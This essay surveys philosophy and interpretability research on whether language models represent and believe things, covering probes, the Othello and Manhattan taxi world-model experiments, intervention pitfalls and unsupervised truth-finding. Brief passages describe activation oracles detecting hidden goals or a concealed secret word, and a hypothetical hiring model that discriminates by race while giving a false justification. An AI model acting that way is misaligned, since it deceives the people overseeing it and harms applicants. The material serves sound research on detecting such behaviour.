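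Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against a rival proposal, that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights. That seems right, and it shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean. But it doesn't count against teleosemantics, which allows two identical networks to differ in content because they have different histories.

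They accept that people can learn from a model's answers. On their view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, much as they might read a sentence an ant had accidentally traced in sand. This explains how readers can understand the answers, but not why so many of the answers are true.

### Human feedback

Chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict text. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the judges prefer true responses, training favours states that carry information about the world, because such states help the model give true answers. Success then depends on the facts, not only on what comes next in a text. Williams agrees that this changes the model's task. After such training, a model that still calls Warsaw the capital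 has failed, even if most people would write the same.

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd for such a marginal stage of training to determine whether a model's states have content, when models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is different from performing well, since simple animals can have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any.

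Schüle raises the possibility that this training mostly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged. A state can gain a new function without changing, just as a feather that first provided warmth gains one when selection preserves it for helping with flight. But the training has to preserve the state because of what it now does. The usual methods also penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour, so the latitude direction might survive because of that penalty rather than because it leads to true answers. Engineers could test this by removing the penalty and checking whether accuracy rewards alone preserve the direction.

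In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that training on human judgments at best connects a model to the world indirectly, through the people who judge it. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, whereas a model is corrected only when a person disapproves of its words. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics loses its force when applied to systems selected for adequate language rather than to animals.

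The states' content does depend on human judges, but this does not show that the states lack content. A child also learns many words from a teacher's corrections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general reply that depending on people explains how a state came to be about something, not whether it is. Still, judges reward what they believe. If they all think that Rome is south of New York, they will favour the false answer, and the resulting state may have the function of matching their opinions. If they check an atlas, the truth of the answers more plausibly explains which states survive. So the content depends partly on how the judges worked.

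### Tools, robots and images

Connecting a model to the world does not in itself change the function of its states. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new functions. Similarly, a chatbot that can look up coordinates on a map will give better answers, but its latitude direction keeps the same function.

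The case is different when the results of a model's actions feed back into its training. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot do something physical. A state that tracks a cup's position can then fail in much the same way as a frog's state can, because the robot's hand will miss the cup.

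They add that in systems with memory, tools and several models, it is unclear which part has the content. A latitude, for example, could be in a model's activations, in a saved note, or in a loop that consults the note when the latitude is needed.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, receives information about the world through photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière still doubt that its states are about the world, because its training rewards only correct matching. This doubt seems hard to reconcile with their argument that a model trained on Othello can represent the board because doing so helps it predict moves. By the same reasoning, a state in CLIP that tracks dogs should be able to represent dogs because doing so helps it match photographs with captions. Either both models have states about more than their training data, or the case for the Othello model is weaker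 than they think.

### Chance duplicates and exact copies

Teleosemantics makes content depend on history, so a network could lack content even if it matched a trained one exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that engineers set a new network's weights at random and happen to get the weights of a fully trained model. In their view, the network's states, like Swampman's, have no functions at first, though even brief training would start to change that.

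They also say that the duplicate's states carry no information about the world, because they have no causal history. This is more doubtful. Given the names of a thousand cities, the duplicate computes the same activations as the trained model, so its activations have the same mutual information with latitude, and a linear probe would work equally well on both models. The duplicate would also seem to meet Yetman's four conditions, which concern only what a system can do now. Only a requirement that the correlation between states and world has the right causal origin would exclude it.

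In another of their cases, a network is trained only to predict text but by chance ends up with the same weights as a model also trained on human feedback. Its weights suggest a training history it didn't have, so it would lack any content the other model got from human feedback. If both networks put Oslo at 60° north, the model trained with feedback might be representing the city, while the text-only network was representing only how people write about it.

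An exact copy is a different and far more common case, because companies run many copies of the same model at once. The copy gets its weights from the original, so it shares the original's history of selection. Similarly, a newborn animal's heart has a function before it has kept that animal alive for long. If the original's states have content on Shea's theory, the copy's should too.

The chance duplicate would also soon acquire a history. Engineers could discover its abilities only by testing it, and if they kept it because it answered questions about cities correctly, their choice would be a kind of selection.

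## Whether a network uses the information found in it

A probe that reads Oslo's latitude from a language model's activations would work equally well if no later layer used the latitude. The probe might also have computed the latitude from other information in the activations. Researchers need to rule out both possibilities before they can say that the model knows where Oslo is.

### What a probe's success shows

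Researchers usually score a probe by its average penalty in bits on new inputs, as in the measure of usable information. Apart from sampling error, this penalty sets a minimum for the mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations *h*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − average penalty

If half of all sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe's average penalty is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this is direct evidence of representation if representing something means carrying information about it.

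A probe can easily find information in a network's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the data processing inequality to argue that, under a mild assumption, activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore find the property by computing it from the activations, even if the network had not computed it.

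In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing probes with a *control task*. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as type 17, and trained the probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe and a more complex one both identify parts of speech 97 percent of the time. If the linear probe gets 70 percent of the random labels right and the complex one gets 92 percent, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points, and the linear probe's success is much stronger evidence of what the network has learned.

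Another check is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. These probes often do better than guessing, because random weights scramble the input without destroying it. Only the amount by which a probe on the trained network beats them is evidence that training built something. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes a similar comparison by measuring how much usable information a layer adds to what a probe can already extract from a simpler baseline.

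None of these checks shows that the network uses the information. Even a linear probe can pick up what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls leftover information, which an earlier layer used but no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common view that linear probes reveal the features a network uses, while complex probes may find features it doesn't use. Leftover information makes the first part of this view too optimistic.

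### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) explains how to test a language model for three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

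A successful probe shows that the first condition holds. To test for use, the experimenter has to remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers use the activations, so the experimenter can't be sure of having removed the information those layers use. Harding suggests using probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and counting only probes that resemble what those layers could plausibly do. For example, the probes might have to be linear and no larger than necessary. The experimenter alters the activations until all these probes predict the property with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same.

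The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If the experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, each word should appear about half the time. If the network instead continued with "was" 99 percent of the time and "were" 1 percent, the output might be worse, but the verb would still usually be singular, so the edit would not show that the network had been using that information.

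Researchers can test for misrepresentation by examining a network's mistakes. Suppose a network classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, changing nothing else. If the network then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word.

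Experimenters cannot check every other property, and Harding accepts that real experiments only approximate these tests. One practical safeguard is to compare the edit with random edits of the same size.

*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. It also describes a map that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. The map would never mislead a driver who keeps to the highways, so correcting it would not improve the driving, and Harding's test would find no misrepresentation. This is a gap in the test, though trying a wider range of journeys would close it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the misrepresentation condition redundant for its own purposes, since its test for use already involves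 switching true and false.

### The Othello networks

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) began the best-known experiments on use in *Emergent World Representations*. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts sequences only memorises statistics or also represents the process that produced the sequences. They chose Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

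Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. They also trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which left out a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with all four openings, this network still had an error rate of 0.02 percent, so it could not have been relying on stored games.

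They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did only slightly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its power alone does not explain its success on the trained network.

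To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the board encoded in its activations. For example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified a white disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers tended to restore the original colour from the record of earlier moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average was 0.06.

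Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler code for the board than the nonlinear one those results had suggested. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were right 99.6 percent of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for colour never did better than 75 percent.

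The difference arises because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two facts: whose turn it is and whose disc it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. A weighted sum can't compute this combination. The network held the information in a simple form, but researchers missed it because they probed for black and white discs instead of the current player's and the opponent's.

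The new probes also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Erasing a disc gave 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a similar linear code, even in a one-layer network.

However, the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. It may have been using shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the board changed its late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so it seems to have used both the board and the shortcuts.

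Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. With a much smaller set of tournament games, those rates were between 22 and 37 percent.

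Yuan and Søgaard worried that probes might be finding accidental correlations, so they looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. They found very similar board features across models, with up to 99 percent accuracy even when the method had no matched examples. This makes it less likely that the board was an artefact of one network or one probe. But two models could share a structure that neither uses, so the edits remain the better evidence of use.

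Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a framework that suits these mixed results. They distinguish having a concept of something, tracking the changing state of the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts. The Othello network's representation of the board seems to be an example of the second. They also argue that such mechanisms exist alongside cruder rules of thumb, so it makes little sense to ask which one a whole network relies on.

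### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubt that legal moves and successful probes show that a network has learned its world. They describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

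They propose two stricter tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. When the sequences lead to different states, the *distinction* test checks whether the network allows the continuations that tell those states apart.

Their main example uses taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on lists that each gave a start, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southwest. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

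| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with changed lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both of the new tests. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added errors to routes from the real map at the network's error rate, the map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

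Forced detours exposed the weakness. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 percent of the time. When each turn had a 10 percent chance of being replaced with the legal turn the network rated least likely, only 6 percent of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 51 percent of the time when that chance was 75 percent.

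Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello networks. The network trained on random games, whose board the researchers had edited, did well, but the one trained on tournament games did badly and failed as soon as Vafa's team forced it to make unusual moves. So the Othello evidence for a coherent world model applies mainly to the network trained on millions of random games.

Later work partly answers the taxi result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi problem, but making each layer wider hardly helped. It also changed the start and destination pairs so that a failure to plan a long trip would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

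Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. Given the activations and a turn, a probe could also find the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time.

They tested whether the network used the map by changing the taxi's position in it. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns. While the taxi was at one, they edited the activations to place it at the other. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8 percent of cases when the edit used the activation directions for random intersections.

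The network also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places. Knowing the streets and knowing which way to go were therefore separate abilities.

The researchers think the network failed because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. Training almost never included long rides that were still far from their goal. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours rose from 63 to 72 percent.

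This reply is convincing for the random-walk network, though the repair was only partial. It does not work for the network trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 percent of the intersections to the same standard. It also shows why behaviour alone can't settle the question. A driver with a good map who misreads a street sign may make the same wrong turn as a driver with a bad map. The theorems that capable agents must contain world models do not help here, because they do not cover a system that is good only at the next step.

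Even in this network, a probe can find information that has no known use. A linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses those coordinates.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler predicted where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their paths, and Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's success at prediction is more like Kepler's or Newton's. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions nearly perfectly.

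They then trained the network a little further, to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with Newton's law should pick this up from a few examples, because the force depends simply on the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the distance *r*:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

But the network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to summarise its predictions for five groups of solar systems, and got a different, meaningless law for each group, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

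Vafa and colleagues used a similar method on Othello, training networks further on small datasets in which each board had a random label. A network that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board. The type of network used in the earlier Othello experiments did no better at this than an untrained one. Other networks, when trained to reconstruct the board, often got it wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks learn just enough about the board to determine which moves are legal.

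One objection to the orbit test is that it requires a quantity the network did not need, the planet's own mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network could therefore apply Newton's law of motion correctly without estimating that mass, even though the force depends on it. This can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which was in the network's data.

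In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues replied with a different network design, which predicted positions as continuous numbers and was trained with noise added to its inputs. This network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, they found quantities like Newton's forces in its activations. This suggests that Vafa and colleagues' result applies to one way of building and training a network, not to prediction in general. A network that fits ellipses also has a model of the planets, though it isn't the model Vafa and colleagues tested for.

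The inductive tests measure how a network learns something new, not what it uses for its original task. They show that a network may not apply its internal representation of the board to another task, even though the Othello edits show that it can use that representation to choose moves. Both results bear on whether the network has knowledge, if knowledge should be available for many purposes.

### How interventions can mislead

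An edit can make a network do something it never does on its own. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

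That may be true, but an edit this large is weak evidence for it. Suppose an activation *h* normally lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit computes

*f*(*h* − 5)

where *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. On every ordinary input, the unit's output is 0. If an experimenter sets *h* to 10, the output is 5 and the network's behaviour may change dramatically, although the network never uses *h* this way in normal operation.

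Smaller edits can mislead too, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, but the output depends on it. A true statement gives (1, 0) and a false one gives (−1, 0). Now suppose an experimenter picks the diagonal direction, which is halfway between the two activations, and copies the true statement's value along that direction into the false statement. The two statements differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). The edited state is therefore

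(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes because the second activation has changed from 0 to 1. The experimenter would conclude that the network uses the direction to represent truth, when the network doesn't use its only record of truth. The experiment produced a normal value along the diagonal through an abnormal combination of activations.

An edit can also have no effect even when the network uses the edited information. The later layers of the Othello network tended to restore the original colour of an edited disc, so an experimenter who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the board.

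Good experiments test an edit at several strengths. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network by adding the new position and subtracting the old one. The edit worked in 93 percent of cases when they did both at 1.5 times their usual strengths, but in only 49 percent when they added the new position at its usual strength and subtracted the old one at three times its usual strength. They also compared their edits with random ones, as Harding recommends.

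The best protection is probably a precise prediction. Random damage might easily make the Othello network predict illegal moves, but it would hardly ever produce exactly the moves that are legal on a particular altered board. The impossible boards are therefore good evidence, even though they were unlike anything in the training data.

### Searching for a truth direction

In all these experiments, researchers could label the data because they knew the right answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that training a probe requires this kind of ground truth. But if a model knows something that people don't, nobody can supply the labels. Human labels might also lead a probe to learn what people believe instead of what is true.

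In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. For example, one might say that Oslo is north of Rome and the other that it isn't. They then looked for a probe whose answers fit together as truth and falsehood do. If *p*⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the yes statement being true, and *p*⁻ the probability for the no statement, the penalty is

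(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation for yes statements from the activation for each yes statement, and did the same for no statements, so that the probe could not simply detect the words "yes" and "no".

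Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompts encouraged the models to give wrong answers. But the method gives a probe for falsehood exactly the same penalty as a probe for truth, so someone still has to decide whether a high output means true or false.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem is much broader. Let *q* be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", with *q* = 1 for yes and *q* = 0 for no. A probe could set *p*⁺ = *q* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *q*. The first term is then (*q* − *q*)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. A probe that detects only the word "banana" can therefore get a perfect score.

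This also happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of each pair of statements, and the method often found a direction for the added word instead of the truth. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the method found her opinion. They concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

Walter Laurito and colleagues reduced the problem in 2024 by sorting the activations into groups and subtracting each group's average, which removes distractions such as a random word. They acknowledged that this does not separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used consistency to train language models instead of probes. They searched for a set of answers that the model could easily predict from one another, and trained it on them. On several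 tasks this worked as well as training on correct answers. But it did no better than chance when the goal was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that preference stand out to the model.

In 2026 Callum Canavan and colleagues built harder tests, including some in which another feature was more prominent than truth. None of the methods they tried reliably did well, and combining methods helped only partly. The work since Burns therefore supports Farquhar's diagnosis. We should expect a representation of truth to be consistent, but too many other things are consistent as well.

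### Activation oracles

A probe tests for one thing, which the researcher has to choose in advance. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied a more flexible tool, which they call an *activation oracle*. This is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. For example, a researcher could give it the activations from a conversation and ask whether the other model has a hidden goal.

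Researchers tested oracles on fine-tuned models. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. In another, a model had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle had to report those facts from the activations. The oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but the best ones matched or beat other methods of reading activations on all four main tests.

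Even when an oracle answers correctly, the knowledge might be its own and not the network's. Suppose a researcher gives it the network's activations for the word "Vienna" and asks which country has this city as its capital. The oracle needs to recover only the word from the activations, because it already learned in its own training that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that verbal descriptions of activations often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them, and that a model could pass many of the existing tests without seeing the activations.

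The invented people provide a better test. The oracle never learned which food an imaginary woman likes, so if it can name the food from the other model's activations for her name, the fact must have come from that model. A researcher could confirm this by giving the oracle activations from a copy of the model saved before it learned the facts. If so, the oracle contributes only the ability to read a fact already present in the activations.

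So the answer depends on whether the oracle could have supplied the fact itself. Even if it could not, its success shows only that the oracle can use the information. An oracle is powerful enough that it may extract facts the original model's later layers never use. Showing that the model uses a fact still requires an intervention.

### Which results satisfy which account

Experiments that change a structure or follow it through training are the most useful for the accounts based on action and selection. Beckmann and colleagues followed some of the structure in taxi networks through training. In the training run they examined, the network came to represent direction and legal moves first and precise position later, and it handled detours better as its representation of position improved. That timing suggests that training kept the map because it helped, though a stronger test would remove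 the map at successive stages and measure how much the training loss rises.

| Result | Covariation | Usable information | Successful action | Selected function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful probe succeeds on new inputs | Yes | Only for a reader as powerful as the probe | No | No |
| A linear probe succeeds, but fails on random labels and on an untrained network | Yes | Yes, for a linear reader | No | No |
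| An oracle reports facts it could not have supplied | Yes | Yes, for the oracle | No | No |
| A well-controlled edit changes behaviour exactly as predicted | Yes, if a probe also succeeds | Yes, for the later layers | Yes, if accuracy also improves performance | Not by itself |
| Different sequences that lead to one state get the same continuations | Suggests it | Suggests it | Yes, for tasks that depend on the state | No |
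| Training kept the structure because its link to the world lowered the loss | Yes, on inputs like the training data | Yes, for the later layers during training | Yes, at the training task | Yes |

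## When a represented fact is also believed

Suppose a language model reads a story in which Oslo is the capital of Sweden, and continues it with a scene in which the Swedish king opens parliament there. A probe might find the claim about Oslo in the model's activations, and editing those activations might show that later layers used the claim to write the scene. The model would then represent the claim and act on it, but it would be strange to say that the model believes it. Models also represent claims that appear only in a question or that they attribute to someone else.

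*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how an AI system that runs its own experiments studied claims of this last kind. A model may know that the 2026 World Cup final took place in New Jersey, and then read that James believes it took place in Los Angeles. It should answer "New Jersey" when asked about the final and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small model, the answers to these two kinds of question depended on different *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about the other person's belief from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71 percent. Switching off a few other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 percent, but the model correctly answered every question about the other person's belief. Those heads probably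 stop the model from repeating whatever answer the prompt mentions.

So even a small network can distinguish what is true from what James thinks. But this doesn't show that it believes the former, because it might only be distinguishing what most writers would say from what James would say.

### Truth as the standard for belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) argues that belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but they do make one by believing it. The belief might help them by making them more confident in the kitchen, but it is still defective because it is false.

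By this standard, they argue, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that its states represent the world, so this objection is separate from the vector grounding problem. In their view, training shapes those states to give the right probabilities for the next token, and a state falls short only if it makes the predictions worse. A simple but false picture of the world might predict the training text better than a true one, and a network that used the false picture would be working as it should. Even an accurate world model would therefore not consist of beliefs, because its accuracy would only be a means to good predictions.

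One reply is that a network may track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein make this reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, and it is also familiar from the debate about grounding.

Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that truth is the standard for the network's states. But if a state helps the network by registering whether claims are true, that may be its selected function, in which case it malfunctions whenever it registers a false claim as true. Whether prediction training produces such a state is an empirical question. The training text includes novels, lies and mistakes, so a network that predicts it well has to track what each writer would say, which depends only partly on what is true.

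Hofweber and colleagues think that other kinds of training could supply the missing standard. Developers could reward a model for truthful answers, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the states the purpose of being true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human judges reward only what they believe and that a camera shows only how things look. But people's eyes also show only how things look, so this is a poor reason to deny beliefs to models alone.

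The standard of truth also explains why beliefs ought to be consistent. The world contains no contradictions, so a set of beliefs that contradict each other must include a false one. Internet text contains plenty of contradictions, and training a model only to match that text does not discourage them. Consistency is central to both main tests for belief in language models, one of which examines a model's internal states and the other its behaviour.

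### Four standards for an inner belief

Researchers can measure how likely a person thinks a claim is by offering real-money bets on it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a language model, because it cannot collect winnings and may not want money. But researchers have full access to the model's activations and can restart it from the same state as often as they need. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for something that labels claims as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to write.

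The best reason to look inside a model is that its behaviour may not reveal what produced it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants. It might reject someone because of their race and then give a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the decision. Reading the model's internal reasons might expose this, even though reading the justification would not.

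They set four standards for such a representation, which can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The first is *accuracy*. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the representation should mostly mark true claims as true and false ones as false. Otherwise the model's beliefs could not help to explain its success. Interpreters of an unknown language similarly begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

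A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. It might instead detect claims that are easy to verify online, or claims that most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on simple statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

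*Coherence* requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and it should be able to mark combinations of claims as well as single ones. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model will not mark it as both even and odd. However, as in the search for a truth direction, other things can be just as consistent, such as the claims in a novel.

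Under *uniformity*, the same method of reading should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it does, researchers can use it where they don't know the answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in 2023. The direction that separated true from false claims about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated sentences. A uniform representation also may not be a belief, since a mark for "people often say this" could work the same way for every subject. And a model might track the truth by a different method in each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but they include uniformity partly because it makes beliefs readable for us.

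The last standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. But what a model does also depends on its aims. Liars rely on true beliefs as much as honest speakers do, so the same change could have opposite effects on what they say. A model can also use a representation of what a character thinks, as in the story about Oslo.

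The standards work much better together. The accuracy standard excludes most novels, and the use standard excludes information that later layers ignore. The hardest thing to exclude is a representation of what well-informed people would say. It would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and a model trained to sound well informed would use it constantly. It differs from belief only where informed opinion is wrong or divided, and researchers have few settled answers to check it against in those cases.

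### Belief as what predicts behaviour

The rival test uses the model's behavior rather than its internal structure. According to *interpretationism*, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its actions well on the assumption that it is rational. For example, we can predict that someone will take an umbrella to work if we assume that they believe it will rain and want to stay dry. On this view, the success of that prediction is enough for them to have the belief.

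Interpretationism has much in its favor. People successfully attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years without seeing inside a brain, so the concept of belief can hardly depend on how brains store information. Interpretationism also deals better with the model that tracks truth differently in each subject. If such a model acted on what it knew as sensibly as a person does, it would be odd to deny that it had beliefs just because its activations were hard to read.

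*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adds that language models can produce text that uses new names to refer to things, which a library cannot do. It argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this ability more easily than the details of the computation do, so anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

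Critics often object that interpretationism attributes beliefs too readily. For example, we could predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell us. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Dennett and others avoid this problem by counting a system as having beliefs only if this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because the expansion of its liquid already explains its reading. The paper still concludes that every viable version of interpretationism attributes beliefs to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue goals.

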